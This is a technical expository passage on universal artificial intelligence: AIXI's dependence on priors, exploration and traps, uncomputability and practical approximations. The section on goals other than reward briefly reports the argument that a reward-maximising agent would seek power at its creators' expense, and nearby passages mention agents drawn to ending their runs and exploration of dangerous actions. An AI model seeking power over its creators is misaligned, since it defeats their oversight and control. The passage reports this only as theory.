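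Leike and Hutter call these constructions "buddy environments", because for each policy there are some that reward it and punish its rivals. Even a policy of doing nothing is therefore Pareto optimal. Pareto optimality may still be a necessary condition, but it doesn't rule out any policy.

One could object that the buddy environments are contrived and should count for little. Discounting them requires assigning weights to environments, and AIXI is the best policy if those weights come from its own prior. The question is then how much depends on the choice of weights.

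### Bayes-optimality and bad priors

AIXI is by definition Bayes-optimal, meaning that no policy has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own mixture of environments. Hutter compares this to the standard treatment of slot machines with unknown odds, in which a gambler starts with a uniform prior over the odds and maximises expected winnings. Many people regard that solution as optimal even though it depends on the prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that a policy is Bayes-optimal exactly when it has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, provided that the score uses the same prior.

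The invariance theorem limits how much a badly chosen reference machine can harm prediction. Leike and Hutter show that no such limit exists for AIXI. They construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow a policy chosen in advance and never test whether another would be better.

We can scale the rewards so that every policy's value lies between 0 and 1, and choose a computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever. We then define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture while the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. If we give this environment about 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture about 1%, the result is still a universal prior, because every environment keeps some weight.

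While the agent obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture give the same probability to everything it sees, so no observation can change their relative weights. Departing from the policy is worth at most 1 if the threat is empty and 0 if it is real, which gives an expected value of at most about 0.01. Obeying is worth whatever the policy would get under the ordinary mixture, so AIXI obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from the policy. If it gets 0.5 from the left lever, it will never try the right one, even if the right one always gives 1.

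AIXI can even do worse than an agent that guesses at random. Suppose the task is to guess bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and the chosen policy is right only on every third bit. Its average reward is one third, so AIXI keeps following it, although random guessing would average one half.

With the figures above, a dogmatic machine needs only about seven extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. By the bound on prediction errors, those seven bits would add at most about 2.4 to a predictor's total squared error over an endless sequence. But switching to the dogmatic machine can remove nearly all the reward an agent might have earned.

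Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference" prior for an agent with two possible actions and a lifetime of m steps. Their machine reads the first m bits of every program as instructions to keep or swap the agent's actions. A 1 in the fifth place, for example, swaps the agent's fifth action for the other one before the rest of the program receives it. All lists of instructions have equal weight, so whichever action the agent picks, the program is equally likely to receive either one. The agent's choices therefore don't affect its expected reward, so every policy is optimal.

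One defence is that nobody would choose such machines, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. The indifference machine is easy to reject because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and works only for a lifetime fixed in advance. Dogmatic machines are harder to exclude. Requiring that the chosen machine and a standard machine can each imitate the other with a short interpreter does not exclude them when the dogma is simple, because both interpreters are then short. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

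The results show that some reference machines are bad, but not that a typical one is. Leike and Hutter accept that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but they conclude that it is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of machine. Pareto optimality doesn't depend on that choice, but it can't single out AIXI because every policy is Pareto optimal. Bayes-optimality does single out AIXI, but only relative to AIXI's own prior, and for any computable policy there is another prior under which that policy is almost exactly as good as the best. A person or program that falls short of AIXI therefore falls short of the best policy under a particular prior.

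### Learning to act well in the long run

A prior might matter less if experience eventually corrected it. An agent is self-optimising if its average reward approaches the average that the best policy for the true environment would earn. The example of heaven and hell shows that no agent can achieve this in every computable environment. But Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising in every environment in a class, then so is the Bayesian agent whose mixture covers exactly that class. Such a policy exists for slot machines, repeated games, prediction problems, and environments with a limited number of situations, each of which the agent can always return to.

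The result applies only to agents with a restricted mixture, so it does not cover AIXI, whose mixture is unrestricted. Leike adds that the theorem has caused much confusion because its original statement was not explicit about which policy generates the history. For environments where the agent can always return to earlier states, the proof also needs a growing horizon, so that the fixed number of steps spent exploring becomes a negligible share of it. If the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in these environments.

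AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, and its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value in any computable environment. But this doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about actions it never takes. For example, an agent that always pulls the left lever can predict the results perfectly and still not discover that another lever is better.

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that this problem affects AIXI under every universal prior, not only under contrived ones. Suppose that a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and that an exploratory action starts a stretch without reward that lasts for nearly all the future the agent takes into account. If AIXI kept exploring forever, its forecasts would become accurate, so each time it was about to explore, it would have to expect almost no reward. But it always assigns some probability to the true environment,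 where the safe action gives 0.5, so the best value it can expect never gets close to zero. AIXI must therefore stop exploring at some point. Another computable environment is identical up to that point and then starts giving a reward of 1 for exploring. AIXI stops exploring there too, so it gets 0.5 less than it could at every step from then on.

Orseau called this the "good enough effect". The agent stops exploring because, given its beliefs, exploring further would not increase its expected reward. This is not a mistake by AIXI's own standard, but it is a reason to doubt that maximising expected reward always leads to learning.

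### Adding exploration

To catch every such change, an agent has to keep exploring forever. Each time it explores, it has to continue for a full effective horizon, the number of steps that covers nearly all the weight it gives to future reward. Otherwise it could stop just before a long detour led to a reward.

In Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for choosing between uncertain options, the agent acts on one hypothesis at a time. It draws an environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon. Then it updates its beliefs and draws again.

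With the two levers, each draw has a 20% chance of picking the environment in which the right lever pays, until the agent tries that lever. After 20 draws, there is about a 1% chance that it still hasn't tried it. If the probability that the lever pays were 2%, AIXI with a horizon always ten steps ahead would never try it, while an agent using Thompson sampling would have an 87% chance of trying it within 100 draws.

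Leike proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that in any environment with some weight in the prior, the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value still available to it shrinks to zero. Informally, if the agent draws an environment that is too optimistic, the disappointing rewards are evidence against it. The agent may learn nothing from drawing one that is too pessimistic, but it will sometimes draw one close to the truth, and the better rewards then count against the pessimistic ones. Leike's proof for environments that involve chance uses different statistical tools, because a disappointing reward may just be bad luck.

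The guarantee holds even with a dogmatic prior. In the example above, about one draw in a hundred would leave out the threat. If the policy for that draw departs from the dogma and nothing terrible happens, the agent has refuted the threat.

Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013) adds exploration to AIXI. When it could expect to learn more than a threshold amount about its environment, it explores for a full effective horizon. Otherwise it acts like AIXI. The threshold falls over time, so the agent never permanently stops exploring. If the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, the average shortfall from the best available value goes to zero. The agent can still keep making bad mistakes, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time. Thompson sampling's guarantee also allows endless mistakes, as long as they become less and less probable.

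Extra exploration can reduce an agent's total reward. In one of Leike's examples, one option always gives a reward slightly below 1, one of n other options gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. With 100 other options, a reliable reward of 0.99 and 100 steps to go, a Bayes-optimal agent takes the reliable reward and gets a total of 1 less than an agent that already knows which option gives 1. An agent using Thompson sampling searches for that option and gets about 50 less. The search would be worthwhile over an endless future, but the guarantee sets no limit on how long that takes, and the rewards in any finite number of steps don't affect whether it holds.

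### Traps

Both guarantees compare the agent with the best it could still do from its present position. If it has fallen into a trap where every action earns nothing, every action is equally good, so the agent counts as asymptotically optimal. Worse, an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore possible traps, because any of them might contain a large reward. Leike quotes Toby Ord's formulation that in an environment with traps, either the agent gets caught or it is not asymptotically optimal. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to explore with actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

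A stricter standard is regret, the total reward the best policy would have earned from the start minus what the agent earned. In the heaven and hell example, an agent's regret after m steps in the wrong half is m, and it keeps growing forever. An agent can keep its average regret close to zero only if the environment lets it recover from mistakes. Leike defines this by comparing an agent that always followed the best policy with one that acted as badly as possible before switching to it. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their prospects disappears over time. In recoverable environments, and with a suitable discount rule, Thompson sampling's average regret goes to zero.

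Whether recovery is enough also depends on the discount rule. If the agent discounts by a constant factor, its effective horizon never grows, so recovery has to become faster and faster to be enough. If the horizon grows, the agent only needs to always be able to recover.

Some actions in the real world have consequences that cannot be undone. AIXI with a dogmatic prior avoids an action forever because of a danger that may not exist, while an agent that explores everything takes the action even if the danger is real. Both agents may have had exactly the same experience before the first attempt, so their observations cannot settle which of them is right. The decision then depends on the prior, and the agent needs either accurate built-in knowledge or someone who can warn it.

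### Goals other than reward

So far the agent's goal has been to collect reward from the environment. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to each complete history of actions and percepts. They do this partly for safety, citing the argument that an agent which maximises a reward signal would seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose to give. A utility function would let designers specify the goal directly, although it can depend only on what the agent does and observes.

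The definition also covers agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. Orseau proposed agents that seek surprising percepts, but Leike notes that they don't work well in environments involving chance, because noise is always surprising. An agent that values information about which environment it is in avoids this problem.

Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing is worth nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring utility functions to be continuous. This means that as a history gets longer, the gap between the best and worst utilities it could still lead to shrinks to zero, so events in the very distant future make almost no difference. They prove that an optimal policy exists under this condition. The new agent still uses a universal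 mixture, so its choices still depend on the reference machine.

Programs that stop printing cause a harder problem. Because of them, the probabilities add up to less than one, as in prediction. This hardly matters if the agent maximizes a sum of rewards, since a program that has stopped adds no more reward. But a utility function over whole histories must also assign a value to histories that end early.

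The missing probability can be read as the agent's chance of dying. In that case the history ends there, and the utility function assigns a value to a life of that length. If all rewards are negative, however, death becomes attractive because it stops the losses. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter described this suicidal behaviour in 2016.

The other reading is that the missing probability represents ignorance. The program does not predict what comes next, but something will. The agent considers every way of spreading the missing probability over possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that judges each policy by the least favourable of these. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation gives no further reward, so this rule gives the same values as ordinary AIXI. If all rewards are negative, the agent expects to keep receiving the worst rewards,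 so it has no reason to seek an ending.

The two readings can lead to different actions. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 safely gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by a half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1 on either reading. If the missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 has a value of only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst outcome after the interaction ends is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, because 1 is the smallest reward in this environment. Always choosing action 2 then has a value of 4/3, so the agent chooses action 2.

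Under the pessimistic rule, a computer can approximate values from below whenever it can approximate the utility function from below. This is not always possible under the death reading. That technical advantage does not make the rule correct. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop when the agent would die, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. They suggest looking for a principled way to distribute the missing probability, as Solomonoff did for prediction by rescaling.

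## Why no computer can run AIXI

AIXI's predictions depend on a sum over infinitely many programs, and no program can work out a limit on how much the remaining terms could add. Computers can calculate π to a thousand places from an infinite sum because such a limit is known. In AIXI's case, a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may be about to print a perfect match for the agent's history, and no general procedure can distinguish it from one that will never print anything. The proof that this problem is unavoidable uses diagonalisation, which constructs, for any predictor a computer can run, a sequence on which that predictor fails.

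### A sequence for every predictor

For any program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for the next symbol, there is a computable sequence on which it never gives the actual next symbol a probability above one half. A second program can print this sequence by running the predictor on the symbols so far, printing the symbol with the lower probability (or 0 if there is a tie), adding it to the history, and repeating.

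A simple predictor might only count symbols. After n symbols, k of them 1s, it gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). This starts at one half, so the second program prints 0. The probability of a 1 then falls to one third, so the program prints 1. The counts are now equal, which returns the probability to one half, and the program prints 0 again. The counting predictor therefore fails forever on 010101…, which M would learn almost at once. A programmer could add a rule for alternation, but the improved predictor would fail on another sequence.

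The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find formal rules for inductive reasoning. In Sterkenburg's account, Putnam required an inductive method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, and the construction shows that no method can meet both requirements.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same construction to prove that M is not computable. If it were, the second program could run M, and M would give every symbol in the resulting sequence a probability of at most one half, so its probability for the first t symbols would be at most 2^(−t). But some program prints this sequence. If that program has 1,000 bits, M's probability for the sequence can never fall below 2^(−1,000), and the two bounds contradict each other by the 1,001st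 symbol.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) applies a related argument to AIXI's actions. It assumes that some program computes AIXI's policy, and constructs an environment that runs this program. The environment gives a reward of 0 while the agent acts as the program predicts, and a reward of 1 forever after the agent does anything else. This environment would be computable, so it would have some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so the value it expects would sink towards 0 and eventually drop below w. But departing from the policy would be worth at least w, because the history would still be consistent with this environment, which rewards departure. AIXI would therefore depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

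For any single lifetime, a finite table could list AIXI's best action after every possible history, and some program contains that table. But no program can take any given lifetime as input and produce the right table for it.

### A sequence for every person

If human thought is computable, the argument applies to people too. Suppose a program could simulate a particular person predicting symbols in a sealed room. A second program could then print whichever symbol that person considers less likely. Chance events in the brain would not help the person, because the second program could estimate the probability of each guess. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) makes this point about predictors in general and concludes that they do no better than random guessing on such a sequence.

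The diagonal argument shows that no computable person is a universal predictor, but it explains very little about human performance. The sequence that defeats a person may be nearly as complex as the person. If simulating the person took 10^15 bits, even M could make about 10^15 wrong guesses before learning the sequence, which would take more than 30 million years at one guess per second. People fail on much simpler sequences, such as every 74th binary digit of π, for reasons unrelated to diagonalisation.

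A minority of thinkers, most famously the physicist Roger Penrose, deny that human thought is computable. Penrose argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of rules would let them prove. Critics usually reply that his argument works only if mathematicians can be sure that their own reasoning is consistent. Even if Penrose were right, people would not necessarily be universal predictors. Sterkenburg notes that the diagonal argument also applies at every higher level of computability. If people could tell which programs halt, for example, a machine with the same ability could print a sequence that they would fail to predict.

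### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable quantities are further from being computable than others, and mathematicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy. Computable quantities, which a program can calculate to any requested accuracy, are at the bottom. Lower semicomputable quantities, such as the probabilities of the "effective" sources described earlier, are next, and a program can only approximate them from below. A quantity is limit-computable if a program's estimates approach it but may move up and down on the way.

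Whether a program ever halts is limit-computable. A computer can answer "no", start running the program, and switch to "yes" if it halts. The answer changes at most once and ends up correct, but a user who sees "no" cannot tell whether it is final. No ordinary computer can settle whether a program halts on every possible input, even in the limit. Doing so would take an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question about halting. Each further level of the hierarchy needs an oracle for the level below.

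M is lower semicomputable, which means a computer can approximate M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−length) to its estimate whenever one of them finishes printing x. But the predicted probability that 0 follows x is M(x0) divided by M(x). The estimates of both rise at unknown speeds, so their ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter prove that M's predictions are limit-computable but not lower semicomputable.

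Choosing an action is harder because two actions may have exactly the same value. If the estimates for both hover around 0.5, a computer cannot tell a tie from a tiny difference, and its choice may keep switching. An agent that accepts slightly less than the best possible value avoids this problem. It can keep its current choice until another action leads by a clear margin, so the choice eventually stops changing.

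A second difficulty arises if the agent has an endless future with discounted rewards. Hutter's original definition counts only the rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another gives 0.01 followed by zero reward forever. The original definition favours the second action. Leike and Hutter count every reward the agent receives, which favours the first action and makes the value easier to approximate.

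| Quantity | Computable? | Limit-computable? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior M(x) | No | Yes, from below |
| M's prediction of the next symbol | No | Yes |
| Optimal policy, original definition | No | No, on some reference machines |
| Nearly optimal policy, original definition | No, on some reference machines | No, on some reference machines |
| Optimal policy, counting every reward | No, on some reference machines | Left open |
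| Nearly optimal policy, counting every reward | No, on some reference machines | Yes |

Even a nearly optimal policy can be uncomputable. In one construction, the reference machine assigns a large weight to an environment with two options. One option gives a reward of ½ at every step. The other gives a reward of 1 at every step if a certain program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. An agent whose choices were close enough to optimal would in effect decide which programs halt, which no computer can do.

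By contrast, an agent that already knows its environment can compute a nearly optimal policy, provided the environment is computable and never ends. It only has to plan far enough ahead that later rewards hardly count. This planning could still take impossibly long in practice, but nearly optimal behaviour is uncomputable because the agent must learn which of all possible programs is the true one.

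### Stopping at a finite time

Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal cannot guide practice unless it is at least limit-computable. They describe a limit-computable quantity as one with an "anytime algorithm", a program that the user can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. If the program has run for long enough, the answer is close to the correct one, but the user does not know how long that takes.

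In the earlier example, three programs of 4, 9 and 12 bits fit the sequence 0101010101, and they predict 0, 1 and 0 as the next symbol. Suppose the 4-bit program is very slow. Until it prints its eleventh symbol, the estimate uses only the other two programs, which give a probability of about 0.11 that the next symbol is 0. When the slow program prints that symbol, the estimate jumps to about 0.97. The user cannot tell from the earlier output that this will happen. No computable rule can determine how long to wait, because a program that followed such a rule would compute M's predictions.

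Sterkenburg concludes that limit-computability is less useful than it seems. Anyone who uses M has to decide at each step when to stop and accept the current estimate. If a computable rule makes that decision, the procedure is a computable predictor and fails on some computable sequence. If no computable rule makes it, a computer can't really produce the predictions.

This is a strong objection to treating M as a method that people could follow. The anytime algorithm is still of some use, because each program it has finished running contributes its correct weight. A user who knows that the relevant programs are short and fast has good reason to trust the estimate, but that knowledge has to come from outside the theory.

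### Powerful predictors are complex

Legg proved in 2006 that no short program can learn to predict every sequence up to some high level of complexity, so such a program can't serve as a fallback for universal prediction. His proof covers predictors that guess the next symbol outright. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it, however much time and data that takes.

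The proof uses the diagonal argument. The program that defeats a predictor consists of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence this program prints is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have complexity greater than n. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be at least n, minus a constant.

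Legg also shows that a predictor of about this size is enough. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. If a programmer knew h, they could build it into a predictor that runs all the programs of at most n bits until h of them have printed one more symbol than the history contains. The predictor then guesses the next symbol from a program that matches the history. Once the history is long enough, only the h endless programs can reach the required length, and only those that print the correct sequence still match. For n = 1,000, storing h takes about 1,021 bits. The predictor uses h to separate the programs that print forever from those that stop, and it could not learn h from the sequence, however long it watched.

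Simple predictors can still learn some complex sequences under Legg's theorem. One that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complex the beginning. A slightly better one can learn any repeating pattern, including patterns far more complex than itself. But no simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. Whether this limit matters for people or machines depends on which sequences the world contains, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

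Legg also identifies a limit on what mathematicians can prove. Suppose a formal system could prove, for some very large n, that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could search the system's proofs until it found one of this kind, then run the predictor named in it. The program would then be a short predictor with the same power, which the theorem rules out. So beyond some level of complexity, powerful predictors exist, but no sound formal system can prove that a particular predictor is one of them.

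### Neth's dilemma

Neth poses a dilemma for Solomonoff's defenders. They excuse M's dependence on a reference machine by appealing to convergence, and its uncomputability by appealing to approximations, but the guarantee of convergence does not apply to the approximations.

For example, suppose Beth uses the counting predictor alone, while Alan gives it a prior of one half and gives the other half to the hypothesis that the sequence alternates forever. Both methods are computable, and both count as approximations of M for some choice of machine and time limit. Now they both see 0101010101. The counting predictor gave this sequence a probability of 1 in 2,772, so Alan is now more than 99.9% sure that it will alternate forever. Beth still gives the next 0 a probability of exactly one half, and her probability that the sequence alternates forever is still zero, so the shared evidence has increased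 their disagreement. If the alternation continues, Alan will approach certainty while Beth's probability stays at zero.

Beth could easily resolve this disagreement by adding Alan's hypothesis. But for every computable predictor she might adopt, the diagonal argument produces another sequence that it leaves out, and someone else's predictor can always include that sequence.

Approximations would again converge under suitable conditions if they all had to rule out the same sequences, but the theory provides no way to choose those sequences.

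Improving their approximations over time, perhaps by doubling the amount of computation with each new symbol, would not help Alan and Beth either, for the reason Sterkenburg gives about stopping. A computable schedule of improvements, together with the approximations it produces, is a single computable predictor.

A third reply is that approximations are just tools, so only the ideal needs to converge. This is consistent, but it doesn't help Alan and Beth. They would need some reason to think their tools are close to the ideal on their data, and no program can check this in general.

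The best solution is probably to stop appealing to convergence. If the choice of machine expresses a person's prior information, as Solomonoff came to believe, defenders do not need convergence to excuse that choice, and they can recommend approximations without contradiction. But they can no longer claim that the theory will lead people with different starting points to agree. This matters for AIXI's use as a benchmark because, although anyone can define an ideal by fixing one machine, two researchers who approximate it differently may get different standards, and more data will not necessarily remove the difference.

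### A mixture without missing probability

Sterkenburg asks why someone who accepts an uncomputable predictor would not prefer a mixture of ordinary computable probability distributions, which does not lose probability as M does when programs stop printing. One possible reason was that such a mixture might be even harder to compute. Removing from M the contribution of programs that eventually stop printing gives a result that is not limit-computable on some reference machines, and Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that a mixture of the computable distributions would not be limit-computable either.

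In August 2026 Cole Wyeth published *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, which gives a construction that goes against this conjecture. Wyeth worked it out with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter. No program can list exactly the programs that define a proper probability distribution, so the construction converts every program into one that does.

The algorithm queries each program for the probabilities of finite sequences, in a fixed order and with increasing precision. It allows the program more time at each stage and moves to the next query only after the program has answered the current one. It also checks that the answers are consistent with each other and with the laws of probability, and permanently stops querying the program if they conflict. It then uses a fixed rule to pick a distribution that agrees with all the answers accepted so far.

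If the program defines a computable distribution, every answer passes and the algorithm converges to that distribution. If not, the algorithm accepts only finitely many answers and picks a computable distribution that fits them. So the final list contains every computable distribution, perhaps more than once, and nothing else. The algorithm may revise its choice for any program many times and can never determine that a choice is final, so the mixture is limit-computable but not computable.

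This puts the new mixture's predictions at the same level as M's. If AIXI used it, environments would never end, and designers would not need to decide whether missing probability means death or ignorance. A designer who wanted the agent to consider its own death would have to describe death as part of an environment. The result also weakens the claim that M is the one natural universal prior, though M still has a lower log loss than the new mixture on some infinite sequences.

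### When prediction could be efficient

A predictor can be computable if it considers only sources that run within a time limit. The diagonal argument does not rule this out, because the sequence that defeats such a predictor can take longer to compute than the limit allows. A computer could then try every program up to a given length. But there are more than 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, which leaves the question of whether there is a faster way.

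*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys research that connects this question to meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to compute measures such as time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps. One theorem in the survey, from another 2026 paper, states that if an efficient algorithm can distinguish strings with short, fast programs from strings with no short program at all, then every source that has a short, fast program can be predicted efficiently. An algorithm is efficient in this sense if its running time grows only as a power of the quantities involved, such as the length of the source's program and the accuracy required.

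The method imitates Solomonoff's by feeding random bits to a universal machine with a time limit. It then needs to sample from the outputs that continue the history. Earlier sampling techniques could take time exponential in the history's computational depth, which is roughly how many bits shorter its description could be with unlimited computing time. The new method divides the history into blocks. Programs receive all the earlier blocks as input and only have to reproduce the current block up to the present symbol. The total depth depends on the length of the source's program, so when the history has many blocks, most of them add very little depth and sampling is fast.

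The efficient method needs far more data than the classical theory, which has no time limits. Suppose the source's program is 100 bits long and the predictions should be within 0.1 of the true probabilities at 90% of the steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the classical theory needs about 100,000 symbols, while the theorem for the efficient method requires about ten trillion. Whether this gap can be closed is an open problem.

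The theorem's condition is also probably false. It would rule out a type of one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on one-way functions. Goldberg and colleagues therefore describe the most general learning problems as intractable if standard cryptographic conjectures hold, but they note that narrower problems may well have efficient solutions.

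A stream cipher, for example, is a short, fast encryption program that turns a secret key of perhaps 256 bits into a long sequence that looks random. The number of wrong predictions M would make on that sequence is at most the combined length in bits of the program and the key, and after those errors it would predict perfectly. If the cipher is secure, no person or practical computer without the key can do noticeably better than guessing.

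## Programs that approximate AIXI

Any program that approximates AIXI has to compromise. It can consider fewer explanations, favour those that run quickly, or sample a few possible futures instead of checking them all. It can also learn from examples, but then it loses its guarantees on unfamiliar data.

### AIXItl

Hutter designed a computable version of AIXI called AIXItl, which uses only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. It searches through programs that are each a complete agent and can use any planning method. The alternative was a single agent that averages over all environments within those limits and plans by searching every possible future. That agent would be guaranteed to match only other agents that plan by exhaustive search, and Hutter noted that such agents play chess very badly in any reasonable time.

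Each of these programs outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect. Since a program could output any number, AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that the estimate never exceeds the program's expected reward under AIXI's mixture environment. Before its first decision, AIXItl checks whether each string of bits up to a chosen length is such a proof, and keeps the programs with valid proofs. At each decision, it runs each one for t steps and takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

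The number of steps needed for each decision grows as t times 2^l. With l = 100 and t = one million, that is about 10^36 steps, which would take 40 billion years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second. The search for proofs happens only once, but it takes roughly 10^307 steps if proofs can be 1,000 bits long.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. This does not guarantee that AIXItl earns at least as much reward. A superb chess program that always estimated zero would pass the proof requirement, but AIXItl would pass it over for a weaker player with a provable estimate of 0.1. Hutter doubts that finding good actions and justifying them are ever completely separate in complex programs, but he concedes that the justification may take too long or may not translate into a provable number.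 AIXItl can also switch programs at every step, which may be a problem in chess because it is hard to take over another player's plan mid-game.

Hutter sees some resemblance to human thinking, because people also consider several responses, estimate the consequences and choose the best. But people do not need a rigorous proof of each estimate, and they do not find their ideas by going through every string of bits.

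### The speed prior

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, makes prediction computable by giving slow programs less weight. In one simple version, a program of length l that takes t steps to print the data has weight 2^(−l)/t, so doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program.

A computer can therefore calculate an upper limit on how much the unfinished programs could still add to the sum, which is impossible for M. Any program that has not printed the data after a million steps will have its weight divided by more than a million. The undivided weights add up to at most one, so the unfinished programs together can add less than one millionth.

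The penalty also changes the predictions. In the earlier example, programs of 4, 9 and 12 bits fit the sequence 0101010101 and predicted 0, 1 and 0 as the next symbol. Suppose the 4-bit program takes 1,024 steps and the others take 16. The 4-bit program now has half the weight of the 9-bit one, and the probability of 0 drops from about 0.97 to about 0.38.

The speed prior therefore works best if fast processes generate the data. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) notes that Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter derived error bounds for such priors in 2016, but only under assumptions about the source of the data. The calculation is still impractical because the computer has to run an enormous number of programs before the rest become negligible.

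### MC-AIXI-CTW

In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that could run on an ordinary computer. It keeps the structure of AIXI's equation but replaces the universal prior with context-tree weighting, a method from data compression, and replaces the exhaustive planning with Monte Carlo tree search.

A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few. One tree might ignore the past, another might look at the previous bit, and a third might look one bit further back only when the previous bit was 1. For each context, the tree counts the 0s and 1s that followed it. If k of those n bits were 1s, the tree predicts a 1 with probability (k + ½)/(n + 1). Context-tree weighting averages the predictions of all trees up to a chosen depth, with more weight on simpler trees. There are 458,330 trees with a depth of up to five, and each extra level roughly squares the number.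 But the trees share branches, so the method can calculate the exact average by updating one node per level for each new bit.

After 0101010101, the tree that ignores the past assigns a probability of 0.5 to the next bit being 0. The tree that looks at the previous bit assigns it 0.9, because each of the four earlier 1s was followed by a 0. If these were the only two trees and they began with equal weight, the second would now have about 140 times the weight of the first. No tree can represent a pattern that depends on more previous bits than the tree's depth, even if a short program can generate that pattern.

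The agent also has to plan. With four actions and 16 possible percepts, the next ten steps have about 10^18 possible outcomes. Monte Carlo tree search uses the model to simulate a sample of these futures. The search mostly picks actions that did well in earlier samples, but also some that it has rarely tried, and it averages the rewards.

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a poker game with three cards, rock-paper-scissors and a version of Pac-Man that showed it only part of the maze. The agent did not know the rules of any game in advance. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeated rock after winning with it and otherwise played at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper in the next round. Scissors breaks even on average, and paper is then certain to win. That certain win comes in one round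 out of four on average, so the best possible average score is 0.25 points a round. The agent came close to the best possible score in this and the other small games. In Pac-Man it learned to avoid walls, find food and flee from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

### Networks trained on random programs

A neural network can learn to imitate Solomonoff's predictor if its training data come from random programs. Suppose a trainer picks programs at random, favoring short ones, and trains a network to predict their outputs one symbol at a time. The predictor with the lowest average log loss on these data is the weighted mixture of the programs. With enough data and a large enough network, the trained network should therefore approach M, except that it covers only programs the trainer has time to run. The search takes a lot of computation, but it happens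 during training. Afterwards, the network only reads a sequence and predicts the next symbol.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained five types of network, in three sizes, on the output of programs in BrainPhoque, a programming language with seven instructions. They ran each program for 1,000 steps, kept up to 256 symbols of output, and trained each network on 64 million sequences. They also trained networks on data from random context trees, for which context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor, and on 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

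On the context-tree data, the largest transformer (the type of network used in today's language models) matched context-tree weighting. On the outputs of random programs, larger networks generally did better, and all of them had a loss below an upper limit on Solomonoff's loss. The limit was loose, so this does not show how close they came to M. The transformers failed when the sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of 256. This is a serious weakness because the theory they approximate is about endless sequences. Transformers trained on random programs showed only a small gain in accuracy on the 15 tasks.

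Later researchers tested such networks on real data. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) used networks with random weights to turn random characters into partly predictable text, then trained a transformer on that text. Without further training, the transformer predicted six simple datasets better than chance. It also beat a model that predicts from the last few characters on some of the datasets, but not on others, even though Bloem had designed the data so that a better predictor existed.

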